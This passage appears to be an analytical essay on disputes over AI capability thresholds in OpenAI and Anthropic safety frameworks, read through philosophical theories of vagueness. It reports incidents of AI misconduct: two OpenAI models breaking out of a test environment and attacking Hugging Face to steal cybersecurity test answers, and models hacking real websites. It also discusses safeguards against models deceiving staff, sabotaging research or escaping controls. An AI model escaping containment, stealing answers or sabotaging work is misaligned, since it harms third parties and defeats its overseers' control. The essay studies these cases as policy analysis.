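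### GPT-5.3-Codex and a column in a table

OpenAI had meanwhile reached a similar position in cybersecurity. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), published on 5 February, describes a programming model that was the first OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity. OpenAI said it could not be certain that the model had High-level abilities. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, was less guarded, writing that the model "hits" High (Fortune, 2026).

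OpenAI had found that past cyberattacks that caused severe harm all required the same three skills. It chose a test and a passing score for each skill. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass all three tests, which OpenAI considered necessary but not sufficient for High. On simulated networks, the model completed 12 of 15 scenarios, compared with eight for its predecessor. On the test of consistency, it scored 90% and its predecessor 87%, a difference of about one challenge out of 34. OpenAI had judged the earlier model too inconsistent for High. If it based that judgement on this test, about one challenge separated a fail from a pass. The security company Irregular found that the new model solved none of the problems in a separate benchmark of multi-stage attacks.

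Critics disputed what OpenAI had to do once the model counted as High, not the classification itself. In *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, Nolan (2026) reports that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused the company of skipping safeguards that its framework required. These safeguards were meant to protect against the model misbehaving, for instance by deceiving staff or sabotaging research, when employees used it on a large scale. If the charge was correct, OpenAI might also have broken the California law that requires large developers to follow their own frameworks. OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied.

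The disagreement centered on a table in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework that lists each threshold's ability, associated risk and required safeguards in separate columns. In the row for High cybersecurity, the safeguards column requires protection against misalignment in any large-scale internal deployment, without further conditions. The risk column, however, describes how a model might escape the company's controls if it had such cyber skills "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction.

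OpenAI said it had meant that condition to apply to the safeguards too, and called its own wording ambiguous. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, replied that it did not look ambiguous to him. The layout of the table favours Calvin, because it lists the required safeguards without mentioning autonomy. OpenAI's reading fits the purpose of the rule, because a model that cannot act alone for long is less likely to escape. A second table in the framework also gives OpenAI some support, because it requires a report on misalignment safeguards when a model has both long-range autonomy and a High capability. But OpenAI explained what it meant only in the system card that accompanied the model, and the Midas Project argued that it should have clarified the rule before the release.

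Both readings are precise, so this part of the dispute is about ambiguity. But accepting OpenAI's reading still leaves the problem of measuring whether GPT-5.3-Codex had long-range autonomy. OpenAI said that the model had not demonstrated it, based on substitute tests and the judgement of its own experts, but admitted that it had no robust test for the ability. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, less capable OpenAI model had already led the world on benchmarks of autonomous work. According to the system card, American government testers saw GPT-5.3-Codex make meaningful progress on hard cyber tasks over tens of hours.

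OpenAI also applied different standards of proof to the two abilities. It treated the model as High in cybersecurity because it could not rule that level out, but as lacking long-range autonomy because it had no evidence of that ability. If it had used the first standard for both, it would probably have had to add the disputed safeguards even on its own reading of the table. The two abilities are also hard to separate. OpenAI could not rule out that the model could automate a cyberattack from start to finish, and its framework gives a cyberattack as an example of what a model with long-range autonomy could carry out.

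### Astra: from "may meet" to "meets"

In July 2026, two OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, another AI company, to steal the answers to a cybersecurity test. One of them was GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had rated High. *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has...* (Nolan, 2026) quotes several outsiders who thought the models had reached the Critical level. OpenAI did not say whether it agreed.

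Under the framework, a model can reach the Critical level for cyberattack in two ways. It can find unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-protected critical systems and turn them into working attacks without human intervention, or it can devise and carry out a new strategy for attacking a well-protected target, given only a general goal. Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, thought the models had met the threshold on a plain reading, but that the words "of all severity levels" were open to dispute. The July attack might not count if a model also had to find the most severe kind of flaw, such as one that gives an attacker deep control of an operating system.

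Astra, which had no part in the July attack, soon produced evidence of that kind. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company concluded on 7 August, based on a few days of tests and expert assessments, that it could not rule out the Critical level. On 18 August, OpenAI took much the same position, writing that Astra "may meet" the threshold. On 1 September, it wrote that Astra "meets" the threshold.

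OpenAI said in its September announcement that Astra had scored 100% on a public benchmark of attacks on known flaws, but that it might have seen some of the answers in training. OpenAI therefore built a new test from 20 serious browser flaws that had become public more recently. Astra did much better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol, and also found and used two flaws that nobody had known about. Finding and using those two flaws was more telling than the perfect score, because the threshold is about unknown flaws.

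In the experts' attacks on a well-protected browser and operating system, Astra broke out of the browser's protective barrier and ran commands on the underlying computer. In the operating system, it combined several flaws to go from an ordinary user's permissions to full control, which largely answers Johnston's doubt about severity.

The published results don't fully show that the model met the definition. The threshold requires success against "many" critical systems, and OpenAI described expert-led attacks on two. Anyone who can break into two such difficult targets can probably break into others, but that is an inference, and "many" is vague. The definition also requires success "without human intervention". Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) quotes OpenAI's Amelia Glaese as saying in a briefing that Astra could do this "without a person guiding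 each step". A model that needed human guidance every few hours would fit Glaese's description but perhaps not the definition. OpenAI seems to have interpreted both requirements loosely, and so classified the model as Critical sooner than a strict reading might have allowed.

Cyber capabilities are also easier to test than biological ones. Experts could let Astra attack real software in a closed environment and see whether it got in. Nobody can check a weapon design by building the weapon, so Anthropic had to judge Mythos 5 by plans and exercises. With more testing, OpenAI went from doubt to a firm conclusion in less than four weeks, while Anthropic remained uncertain about novel weapons across successive models.

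A positive verdict obliged OpenAI to halt development until it had specified adequate safeguards. Such a verdict was also easier to give by September than it would have been in early August. After the July attack, OpenAI paused some training for two weeks and held back its largest planned run for longer while it tightened security. It restarted that run on 28 August, four days before announcing that Astra had crossed the threshold.

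## Does an unknowable cutoff explain the disagreement

More testing settled OpenAI's doubt about Astra, while Anthropic's doubt about novel weapons outlasted several models. An epistemicist might say that disputes like the one over novel weapons last because they concern a boundary that exists but that no test can find. In steps, the explanation is:

1. The capability threshold depends on a vague word.
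2. That word has a sharp cutoff.
3. Nobody can know where the cutoff lies.
4. The disputed model is within the margin for error, so nobody can know which side of the cutoff it is on.
5. That is why informed people disagree about whether the model has crossed the threshold.

Most of the disputed thresholds depend on a vague word, as line 1 requires. For Opus 4 the word was "significantly", and for novel weapons the phrase "functionally substitute" leaves open how good a replacement the model has to be. But line 1 does not fit the main dispute about GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI and its critics disagreed about whether a condition in one column of a table also applied to another column, and both readings were precise.

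Evidence from the disputes can't confirm or refute line 2, because an undetectable cutoff would produce the same documents and test results as no cutoff. The case for line 2 comes from logic, so we can grant it for now and ask whether it helps explain the disagreement. If we do, line 3 is plausible for "significantly" but false for "double", because everyone knows that the cutoff for "double" is 2.

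Line 4 is hard to establish because evaluators can tell that a model is near a cutoff only if they know roughly how capable it is. Suppose that 10 of 33 novices complete a laboratory exercise with a model's help. The estimated success rate is then about 30%, with a standard error of 8 percentage points. An epistemicist can treat the cutoff for "significantly" as another unknown. Suppose she estimates it at 25%, with a standard error of 3 points. The chance that the model is above the cutoff is then about 72%. If she somehow learned that the cutoff was exactly 25%, that chance would rise only to 73%. If a huge trial instead showed that the success rate was exactly 30%, the chance would rise to 95%.

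In this example, hardly any of the doubt comes from the hidden cutoff. If the trial were very large and the word very vague, most of the doubt would come from the cutoff, and epistemicism could plausibly explain it. But evaluators of dangerous capabilities rarely have such good measurements. In Anthropic's trial of Opus 4, for example, each group had only eight to ten people.

### Two tests

Two thought experiments help separate the possible causes of the disagreement. In the full-information test, we suppose that everyone knows every fact about what the model can do, how people fare with its help and how they would have fared without it, and we ask whether they would still disagree. We exclude the position of any hidden cutoff from these facts, because including it would by definition end any dispute about a vague word.

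In the fixed-wording test, we keep the evidence the same and suppose the developer had written the threshold in exact terms, with a number where possible. The number must fall within the range the original wording could reasonably cover. Otherwise, a developer could end any dispute by setting the threshold far from the model's capabilities.

Full information removes poor measurement. It also removes disagreement about standards of proof, because nobody has to decide how much evidence is enough for something everyone already knows. Exact wording removes vagueness and ambiguity. A dispute is about evidence if full information would end it and exact wording would not, and it is about words if the reverse is true. If it is about words, we can then ask whether the parties could settle it by saying which of two meanings they had in mind.

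| Case | With full information | With exact wording | Main cause | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automated research | Mostly ends | Continues | Measurement | Fairly high |
| Claude Opus 4 | Might leave some doubt | Continues | Measurement | High |
| Novel weapons (Mythos 5) | Probably continues | Continues | Measurement and unclear wording | Low |
| Astra, in August | Ends | Continues | Measurement | High |
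| GPT-5.3-Codex | Continues if the model lacks long-range autonomy | Mostly ends | Ambiguity | High |

For Opus 4, Anthropic came close to running the fixed-wording test in practice. Its trial gave an exact figure, an uplift of 2.8 times, but Anthropic still couldn't tell whether the true uplift was higher. With full information, people might have hesitated over whether the help was "significant", but Anthropic knew too little for that to become the main difficulty.

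In August, OpenAI was unsure what Astra could do, and that doubt ended when experts let the model attack real software. A strict reader could still ask the separate question of whether success against two systems counts as "many".

An exact test score for cyber skill would not have settled the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, because nobody disputed its High classification. OpenAI needed to state exactly when the safeguards applied. Full information about the model might also have ended the practical dispute. Both readings of the table required the safeguards if the model had long-range autonomy, so the parties would then have had no reason to argue about the layout. If it lacked that autonomy, whether the safeguards were required would still have depended on how the table was read.

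Epistemicism is most plausible as an explanation of the disagreement over novel weapons. Even if evaluators knew exactly which specialists Mythos 5 could replace, and how much it would raise every possible attacker's chance of success, they might still disagree about whether it "functionally substitutes" for scarce expertise. Part of that disagreement would arise because the policy doesn't specify how often the team has to succeed. Anthropic could specify this, but some vagueness would probably remain about how closely the model's work had to match an expert's. However, an exact threshold would not have produced a verdict either, because nobody can run the decisive trial. Since nobody knows how close the model is to the threshold, it is hard to say whether the vagueness or the lack of a trial matters more.

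These five cases may understate the role of vagueness. When staff quietly decide a borderline case, outsiders have nothing to dispute. The cases that become public tend to be ones where somebody noticed weak evidence or an odd reading of the rules.

Vague words probably matter more in risk ratings than in capability thresholds. In August, Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". Webull reports that the company thought its existing arguments would probably still support "very low", but chose the more cautious rating because of uncertainty. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, was inclined to say "medium", and doubted that anyone had a strict definition of these ratings. Even if he and Anthropic both knew the chance of catastrophe was half a percent, they might choose different words.

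Even here, Anthropic and Mowshowitz disagree about the facts. Anthropic argues that its monitoring would probably catch seriously misaligned behaviour. Mowshowitz replies that, until it carried out a large review of past tests, the company failed to notice 141,006 test runs in which models had unintended internet access, including three incidents in which they hacked real websites.

### A threshold with a known number

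Anthropic partly carried out the fixed-wording test when it redefined its automated-research threshold as a doubling of the pace of progress. If vagueness had been the main problem, the new definition should have made verdicts easier. But by August the company said "we are less confident in this assessment" than before, SiliconANGLE reports, and in November METR still thought the July models had plausibly crossed the threshold.

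Measurement error explains this well. If estimates of the pace have a standard error of 0.3, an estimate of 1.4 leaves about a 2% chance that the true pace is above 2, and an estimate of 1.7 leaves about 16%. At METR's figure of 1.97, the chance is close to even. Doubt grows as progress speeds up, even though everybody knows where the cutoff is.

The trial was partial because the definition still contained vague words such as "significant" and "substantially". Anthropic changed the definition twice more within five months, so the parties did not always apply the same one. Some of the remaining disagreement may therefore be about words, although METR and Anthropic mainly reported doubt about the numbers.

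Anthropic also has an exact number for the threshold's other condition, that its models could replace its whole research staff. An internal benchmark called CoBench measures how often a model can find the root cause of problems that the company's staff have already solved. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic thinks a model that scored 85% could fully replace its researchers. The company's unreleased Model 2 scored 62.8%. Mowshowitz disputes much else in the report but agrees that Claude cannot yet replace the researchers.

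That agreement is due more to the size of the gap than to the exact number, since almost everyone would have said the same without a benchmark. A closer result could easily start an argument. Mythos 5 scored 50.3%, below the earlier Mythos Preview's 54.8%, although Anthropic had left out the problems that Mythos Preview could reliably solve. If scores can move several points in an unexpected direction, a score of 84% would leave plenty of room for doubt.

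### From not knowing to disagreeing

Line 5 does not follow from lines 1 to 4. Those lines imply that nobody knows whether the model has crossed the threshold, and people who don't know something usually say so. For example, people who have only glanced at a jar of coins don't insist that it holds 301 rather than 300. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a norm of asserting only what we know, and uses it to explain why people who discuss twilight keep to the clear cases. If evaluators followed this norm, they would suspend judgement near a hidden cutoff instead of giving opposite verdicts.

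The best-informed people often suspended judgement. Anthropic said it had "not yet determined" whether Opus 4 had passed its threshold. METR reports that its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain about how to interpret the evidence on automated research. But poor measurement would make them hesitate even if the cutoff were knowable, so their caution doesn't favour epistemicism.

Wright lists the reactions that people usually take as signs of vagueness: speakers may hesitate even when they have all the relevant information, disagree irreconcilably, or agree that any clear verdict would be improper. A hidden cutoff naturally explains the hesitation and the agreement to give no verdict, but an epistemicist has to add something else to explain why one person says "crossed" and another says "not crossed".

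One possible explanation is that the parties had different evidence. Cotra, who thought Anthropic had already crossed the automated-research threshold, had seen only the public version of METR's study, while Anthropic had its own internal data. Different evidence can't explain every difference, since METR and Anthropic worked from the same private figures.

People with different standards of proof can also draw opposite conclusions from the same evidence. Suppose two evaluators both think there is a 40% chance that a model has crossed a threshold. One reports a crossing whenever the chance is above 20%, and the other only when it is above 50%. They give opposite verdicts even though they agree about the evidence, the wording and the probability. Something similar happened with Opus 4.6. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), METR did not object to how Anthropic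 had presented the available evidence, but it did not think the evidence supported the company's conclusion.

The choice of default also matters. gentic.news argues that gaps in measurement bias verdicts towards "not crossed", which is true when a developer waits for positive evidence before declaring a crossing. The bias ran the other way for Opus 4, because doubt alone was enough to require stronger safeguards.

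Anthropic seems to disagree with itself in its two November verdicts. Zinner notes that the two documents are dated only one day apart, and the evidence can hardly have changed overnight. The verdicts more likely differ because they covered different things.

Incentives are harder to observe, but they should bias people's judgments in a consistent direction. People who are merely guessing where a hidden cutoff lies should err in both directions. Égré and Spector (2024), in *Explaining vague language*, discuss a model in which a speaker calls a man of 190 centimetres "tall" and a man of 180 "short", but uses each word half the time for a man of 185. Two such speakers would disagree about the middle man half the time, and neither would consistently be the one who called him tall.

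The AI disputes look less random. In the disputes over automated research, OpenAI's July models and GPT-5.3-Codex, outsiders were more willing than the developer to say that a model had crossed a line or needed more safeguards. Developers bear the cost of safeguards, and that incentive may have affected their judgement, but outsiders may also simply have wanted more caution. There are only a few cases, and they are not a fair sample, because critics seldom complain in public that a company has been too careful.

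People's positions can affect whether they speak up. *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (Horne, 2026) reports that OpenAI did not officially call Astra artificial general intelligence (AGI), while the company's president, Greg Brockman, said he personally thought "we're there". Brockman presumably had much the same information as the colleagues who approved the official line, but a personal opinion commits the company to less than an official statement does.

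The epistemicist's best reply is that people often don't realise that they don't know. An evaluator whose model is slightly too close to the cutoff for her to know which side it is on will feel much like one whose model is just far enough away to know. She may give a verdict believing she knows it is correct.

She may also have no choice, because a safety framework requires a committee to apply the safeguards or leave them off, even if it would prefer to say nothing. People's guesses about a vague word also vary with their own circumstances. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science reports that a 16-year-old and a 50-year-old will judge differently who counts as old, and that people's own height partly influences whom they call tall. A virologist who has worked on pandemics and an engineer who has not might likewise disagree about what counts as "significant" help with a weapon.

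These additions explain why people with the same evidence give opposite verdicts, but they would explain it equally well if there were no cutoff. The same people, with the same backgrounds and deadline, would still give the same verdicts. Because nobody can detect the cutoff, it doesn't influence what anyone says, although it affects which of them is right.

An epistemicist can accept this. Williamson's theory is meant to explain why a question about a borderline case has an answer that we cannot find, and it can do that without predicting who will disagree with whom. It also makes sense of the parties' usual assumption that at least one of them is mistaken. Wright would say that in a true borderline case neither of them has to be mistaken.

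### An experiment on vague words

If epistemicism describes how people think as well as how words work, people should treat "tall" much as they treat an exact quantity they are unsure about. Bonini, Osherson, Williamson and a colleague tested this idea in *On the Psychology of Vague Predicates* (1999).

They gave questionnaires about vague words to 652 students at Italian universities. About half had to name the smallest height at which it is true to call a man "tall", and the others the greatest height at which it is false. The students answered similar questions about other words, such as "old" for a person and "long" for a film.

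The two groups' answers were far apart, though they should have been close together if both groups had been reporting their best guess at a single cutoff. In one of the studies, students put the start of "tall" at 179.6 centimetres on average and the end of "not tall" at 164.1. The researchers suggested that people would rather withhold a word that applies than use one that doesn't, so someone unsure of the boundary would name a safely high figure for "tall" and a safely low one for "not tall".

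Theories that allow a region where "tall" is neither true nor false also predict a gap, so the researchers ran another study on exact quantities that most people don't know, such as the average height of 30-year-old Italian men, and found the gaps again. They concluded that people mentally represent vague words in the same way as words with sharp boundaries whose position they are unsure of.

In *Vagueness, Logic and Use*, Serchuk, Hargreaves and Zach suspected that the questions had created the gaps. The instructions were to give the smallest height that makes a man tall, but students could correctly fill in the blank with any height at or above which a man counts as tall. A student who thought tallness began at 170 centimetres could truthfully write 180, because every man who is 180 or taller is also tall.

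Serchuk and colleagues repeated the experiment with 713 undergraduates in Calgary and Toronto. Some received the original questions in English, and others a version that asked only for the smallest or greatest value. The table shows the average lowest value at which students said a description applied, minus the average highest value at which they said it didn't. A positive figure is a gap and a negative figure is an overlap. Brackets mark differences that could easily be due to chance.

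| Description | Italy, original wording | Canada, original wording | Canada, clearer wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tall man | 15.4 cm | 5.2 cm | −6.7 cm |
| Old person | 14.3 years | 6.3 years | (−4.9 years) |
| Long film | 43.2 min | 20.4 min | (−7.3 min) |
| At least average height | 21.0 cm | 3.2 cm | −2.8 cm |
| At least average age | 19.9 years | (−3.5 years) | −7.2 years |
| At least average film length | 47.4 min | (3.5 min) | (−0.6 min) |

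None of the gaps remained with the clearer wording. An ambiguous question had produced most or all of the apparent evidence about vagueness. Even with the original wording, two of the three gaps for exact quantities did not appear in Canada, which weakens the claim that people treat vague and exact words alike.

The overlaps are not good evidence for a rival theory. Some of the answers must have been very strange, since the heights in one group had a standard deviation of 68 centimetres. Serchuk and colleagues also object that the questions assume there is a smallest height at which a man is tall. A consistent epistemicist would leave the answer blank, and some of the Canadian students did, or wrote that the question was absurd. Serchuk and colleagues add that epistemicists could just as easily have predicted no gap, if both groups were trying to identify the same unknown boundary.

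In *The Psychology of Vagueness*, Alxatib and Pelletier interpret the Italian results as partial support for a region where neither "tall" nor "not tall" is true. Bonini and colleagues had rejected that view partly because people find no sharp edges to such a region when they examine their own thoughts. Alxatib and Pelletier reply that people find no hidden cutoff for "tall" either, so the objection would apply equally to epistemicism.

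Even a successful experiment would have provided little evidence about whether cutoffs exist, because people could mistakenly treat vague words as if they had hidden boundaries. It could have supported the epistemicist's account of why people hesitate, but after the Canadian results it offers that account very little support.

### Cutoffs that their authors can move

Anthropic can rewrite its threshold whenever it likes, whereas nobody controls the meaning of the English word "tall". If "significantly help" in the old threshold for novel weapons had a hidden cutoff, the company did not need to find it before dropping the phrase.

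An epistemicist can answer that replacing the threshold doesn't settle whether a model had crossed the old one in April. That depends on the wording in force in April, and nothing Anthropic wrote in May could change it. This could matter under California's law, since a company couldn't use a later definition to show a regulator that it had complied on an earlier date.

But a court could decide such a case without finding a hidden cutoff. It could ask whether the company's interpretation had been reasonable, or who had the burden of proof. And before the event, a developer cannot use a line that nobody can find to guide its decisions. MacFarlane similarly asks what difference the location of a threshold would make in ordinary conversation if the speakers could never know it.

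In practice, a company's own view of the danger may matter more than the exact meaning of its policy. Mowshowitz expects that if a model technically crosses a threshold but seems harmless, the developer will change the threshold or find another way to ignore the crossing. He also expects developers to treat an obviously risky model as having crossed a threshold even if it technically hasn't. If he is right, a hidden cutoff in the wording would seldom determine what safeguards a model gets. Mowshowitz doesn't think it should work this way. He accepts that companies sometimes have good reason to relax a rule, but he thinks they should need much stronger grounds when a model is about to break it.

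A developer may also have a good reason for choosing a vague word. Égré and Spector argue that vague language can sometimes convey more than precise language, because it lets a speaker communicate her uncertainty. A company that doesn't know how much help with weapons would be dangerous might write "significantly" to avoid claiming more knowledge than it has. On the epistemicist's account, the company would still have committed itself to an exact level.

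In such a case, the company most needs to know how much help would be dangerous, and it can't settle that by changing its wording. The automated-research threshold is an example. Mowshowitz quotes Anthropic as saying that a doubling of the pace of progress is a potential early warning, and that the most acute danger would be a gain of between a thousandfold and ten-billionfold within a year. If a normal year brings a ninefold gain, as in the company's own example, a thousandfold gain is about 3.1 times the normal pace, and a ten-billionfold gain about 10.5 times. Anthropic could move its warning line from 2 to 1.8 or 2.5 by publishing a new version of the policy, but it can't choose the pace at which progress becomes too fast to control, and it might discover that pace only by approaching it.

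## What other accounts of vagueness say about the same disputes

Real disputes about capability thresholds mix vague wording with weak evidence and different standards of proof, so an invented example can help isolate the vague wording. Nadia and Paul evaluate a model for a developer whose threshold covers any model that gives novices "significant" help. In a very large trial, 10% of novices completed a harmless laboratory exercise without the model, and 25% completed it with the model. Nadia and Paul accept both figures. They agree that "significant" refers to how far the success rate rises, that a rate of 15% or less with the model would clearly fall short, and that 40% or more would clearly be enough. Nadia says the model's help is significant, and Paul disagrees.

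An epistemicist thinks that either Nadia or Paul is right but that neither can know which. Other philosophers doubt that the question has a right answer, and they disagree over whether Nadia and Paul should give verdicts at all.

### Truth on every way of drawing the line

People could make a vague word exact in many ways without misusing it. Supervaluationists call each of these ways a precisification. Here, a precisification sets the lowest success rate that counts as significant. For simplicity, suppose this rate can be any whole percentage from 16 to 40, which gives 25 precisifications. Supervaluationists count a statement as true if it is true on every precisification, false if it is false on every one, and otherwise neither.

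The model's 25% counts as significant on 10 precisifications of the word and is too low on the other 15. "The help is significant" is therefore neither true nor false, and Nadia and Paul have both claimed more than the meaning of "significant" determines.

Kit Fine (1975), in *Vagueness, Truth and Logic*, argues for this approach from the logical connections between borderline statements. Suppose another model raises the success rate to 27%. Its help is borderline too, but it would be false to say that the 25% model gives significant help and the 27% model does not, because every precisification that counts 25% as significant also counts 27%. We could not get this result by treating "indefinite" as a third truth value and working out the value of a compound statement from the values of its parts. Fine's example is a blob on the border between pink and red that is also borderline small. "It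 is pink and red" is false, while "it is pink and small" is indefinite, although each part of both statements is indefinite.

Supervaluationists can also keep classical logic. "The help is significant or it isn't" is true on every precisification (each acceptable way of making "significant" precise). So is "there is a lowest success rate that counts as significant", because each precisification sets a lowest rate, though the rate varies between them.

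Many people find it hard to accept that there is a lowest rate when no particular rate is the lowest. Fine compares this with ambiguity. Suppose John went fishing at the river bank and did not go to the bank that holds his money. "John went to the bank or he didn't" is true on both meanings of "bank", although neither half of the sentence is true on both. Fine admits that the law of excluded middle still feels wrong for vague statements, but defends it by pointing to the advantages of the theory as a whole. The limits of 16 and 40 also look suspiciously sharp, and he replies that it is itself vague which precisifications are admissible. A supervaluationist must also reject the disquotational principle, on which Williamson's argument from truth depends.

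MacFarlane's *The Things We (Sorta Kinda) Believe* discusses another objection, from the philosopher Stephen Schiffer, that someone who recognised a statement as neither true nor false would not be tempted to assert or deny it. The evaluators Nadia and Paul clearly are tempted. Keefe (2016), in *Degrees of belief, expected and actual*, replies that a theory of what makes vague statements true need not describe what people think when they face one. They may say they don't know, half believe the statement, or fall back on a hedge such as "tallish". This reply is fair, but it leaves supervaluationists no better able than epistemicists to explain why two well-informed people give opposite verdicts.

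Fine thinks people can close a gap in a word's meaning by deciding the open cases, and that this extends the meaning without changing it. If a developer's threshold specified only the clear cases and the developer later ruled that 20% was enough, Fine would say it had completed its old threshold. Soames, who also thinks vague words are only partly defined, would say it had written a new one. Whether a company has clarified its policy or changed it may therefore depend partly on a theory of meaning.

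### Truth by degrees

Degree theorists hold that a statement can be partly true. Iacona and Iaquinto (2025), in *Quantitative supervaluationism*, calculate the degree by adding the weights of the precisifications on which the statement is true. Precisifications that fit the word's meaning better can have more weight. If all 25 have equal weight, Nadia's statement is true to degree 0.4 and Paul's to degree 0.6, so neither is completely mistaken, but Paul is a little closer to the truth. Different weights could make Nadia's statement truer than Paul's, and nobody knows how to measure the weights.

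Dorothy Edgington uses "verities", which are degrees of closeness to clear truth that combine like probabilities. Keefe (2021), in *Prefaces, Sorites and Guides to Reasoning*, explains how Edgington applies them to the sorites paradox. The conclusion of a valid argument can fall short of clear truth by as much as the sum of its premises' shortfalls. Suppose we start from a success rate of 40%, which is clearly significant, and go down one percentage point at a time. At each step we deny that the higher rate is significant while the lower one isn't. Each denial is false on only one of the 25 precisifications, so it has a verity of 0.96. The argument is persuasive because every step is nearly true, but after 25 steps the shortfalls of 0.04 add up to 1, and the conclusion that 15% is significant can be completely false.

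Keefe objects that people find the general claim, "one percentage point never makes the difference", just as persuasive as the individual steps, even though it has a verity of 0 because every precisification has a cutoff somewhere. Edgington treats the steps as basic and the general claim as built up from them, whereas Keefe thinks the steps depend on the general claim. Hardly anyone has considered the step from 23% to 22% separately, and people accept it because they already believe that one point is too small to matter.

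Williams (2011), in *Nicholas JJ Smith*, explains Nicholas Smith's theory that a word is vague if applying it to two very similar things always gives statements that are very similar in truth. In Smith's theory, "A and B" is only as true as the less true of its two parts. Suppose "the 25% model's help is significant" is true to degree 0.4 and "the 27% model's help is significant" is true to degree 0.48, so that "the 27% model's help is not significant" is true to degree 0.52. Then "the 25% model's help is significant and the 27% model's is not" is true to degree 0.4, when it should be 0. MacFarlane, who discusses the same problem with two men of different heights, finds this result highly counterintuitive, even though someone might get used to half-true contradictions because "it is and it isn't" is a natural thing to say about a borderline case. Edgington avoids the result by asking how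 true the second part would be if we had already decided to count the first as true.

Smith also has a formula for cases that involve both vagueness and ordinary uncertainty. Suppose Nadia had run only a small trial and thought the true success rate was equally likely to be 25% or 35%. If her statement is true to degree 0.4 in one case and 0.8 in the other, she should believe it to degree 0.6, the average.

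Keefe objects that this formula cannot describe disagreements like Nadia and Paul's. In her example, Bob and Cam both know how tall Tek is, but Bob is slightly more inclined to call him tall. The formula gives them the same degree of belief because they have the same facts. It would likewise assign 0.4 to both Nadia and Paul, even though they disagree. A degree theorist could answer that the formula describes what people ought to believe, and that people can get it wrong.

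Even then, knowing a statement's degree of truth isn't enough to decide what to do. Keefe adapts an example of Edgington's about a person who wants coffee but has no desire for a drink halfway between coffee and tea. A developer who learns that "the help is significant" is true to degree 0.4 might similarly decide to apply all, some or none of its safeguards.

### Half-believing two things at once

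Nadia may have doubts about her own verdict. Schiffer's *The Things We Mean* (2003) argues that doubts about borderline cases differ from ordinary uncertainty, and that the difference appears when people combine two doubtful statements. Wright's *Vagueness-related Partial Belief and the Constitution of Borderline Cases* (2006) illustrates the argument with Tom, a man who is gradually losing hair and putting on weight.

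Suppose an onlooker gives a probability of 0.6 to "Tom weighs more than 220 pounds" and 0.6 to "Tom has fewer than 7,000 hairs on his scalp". If the two are independent, she should give a probability of 0.6 × 0.6, or 0.36, to both being true. She should therefore lean towards accepting each statement on its own but towards rejecting the claim that both are true.

Suppose Tom is borderline fat and borderline bald, and someone believes to degree 0.6 that he is fat and to degree 0.6 that he is bald. According to Schiffer, she can reasonably believe to degree 0.6 that he is both. MacFarlane finds a similar contrast with coins. We should believe only to degree 0.25 that one fair coin will land heads and another tails. But if one coin is borderline shiny and the other borderline old, it doesn't seem irrational to half-believe that the first is shiny and the second old.

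This is awkward for epistemicists, who think "bald" has a limit as exact as "fewer than 7,000 hairs". On their view, being unsure whether Tom is bald is ordinary uncertainty, so the probabilities of independent borderline claims should multiply as usual. MacFarlane adds that epistemicists should have very little confidence that a long list of such claims is all true, even if they half believe each one.

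An epistemicist can reply that people are poor judges of combinations. Psychologists have found that people often rate "A and B" as more likely than A alone, even when A and B are both exact, so our willingness to half-believe a vague combination doesn't show that half-believing it is rational. Some rival accounts also multiply the values of independent statements to get the value of their combination. Edgington does this with verities, and Daniel Lassiter treats whether a vague word applies as a question of ordinary probability, spread over many precise languages that people might be speaking.

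Schiffer also had difficulty finding rules for his new kind of belief. He first proposed that belief in two statements together should equal belief in the less credible one. A person can have both kinds of doubt about one statement, and Schiffer required all her degrees of belief for and against it to add up to 1. MacFarlane found a case in which they added up to 0.97. Schiffer then suggested averaging the degrees of belief in the two statements instead. MacFarlane's *Reply to Schiffer* gives another case, in which the new rule produces a total of 0.95. The rule also lets someone who believes one statement to degree 0.8 and an unrelated one to degree 0.2 believe both together to degree 0.5, which is more than she believes the second.

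Wright questions whether vagueness could consist in such beliefs. A neurological disorder might give someone the same attitude towards a forecast of snow tomorrow without making the forecast vague. If Schiffer answers that the attitude must come from the person's grasp of a vague concept, then the concept's vagueness explains the attitude, not the reverse. But this objection doesn't help epistemicists much, because the attitude could still be evidence against them even if it is only a symptom of vagueness.

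### Whether both evaluators may be within their rights

Some philosophers think neither Nadia nor Paul has done anything wrong. They start from the idea that if a vague word applies to one thing, it also applies to anything only very slightly different. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* calls this tolerance. Contextualists think people can respect tolerance in any one conversation because the standard for applying the word shifts as they talk.

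Stewart Shapiro's *Vagueness in Context* (2006) gives a version of this view. In a borderline case, competent speakers may go either way without misusing the word or getting a fact wrong. Their verdict then becomes part of the conversation's shared record, which must not contain different verdicts on two nearly identical cases. Shapiro imagines a group of people who go along a row of men, ordered from bald to thickly haired, and have to agree on a verdict about each. At some point they switch from "bald" to "not bald", and they have to take back their verdicts on the last few men they called bald.

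Diana Raffman similarly argues in *Unruly Words* (2014) that a vague word has many permissible stopping places, so a speaker who stops at different places on different occasions has not necessarily made a mistake. Wright argues in *On the Characterization of Borderline Cases* that people are not obliged at any point in a sorites series to withhold both verdicts.

If the standard shifts from speaker to speaker, however, Nadia and Paul may not be disagreeing, just as two people don't disagree when one says "I'm hungry" and the other says "I'm not". Shapiro can reply that Nadia and Paul share one conversation, and that only one of their verdicts can go on its record. Wright doesn't need a shifting standard, because he separates being entitled to a verdict from being right about it. He stays neutral on whether a verdict about a borderline case can ever be knowledge.

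Dorr (2003) says in *Vagueness Without Ignorance* that people don't want to answer yes or no when asked whether a glass that is two-thirds full is "pretty full". He suggests that someone who knew all the relevant facts wouldn't want to either. If the same is true of "significant", neither evaluator should have answered yes or no.

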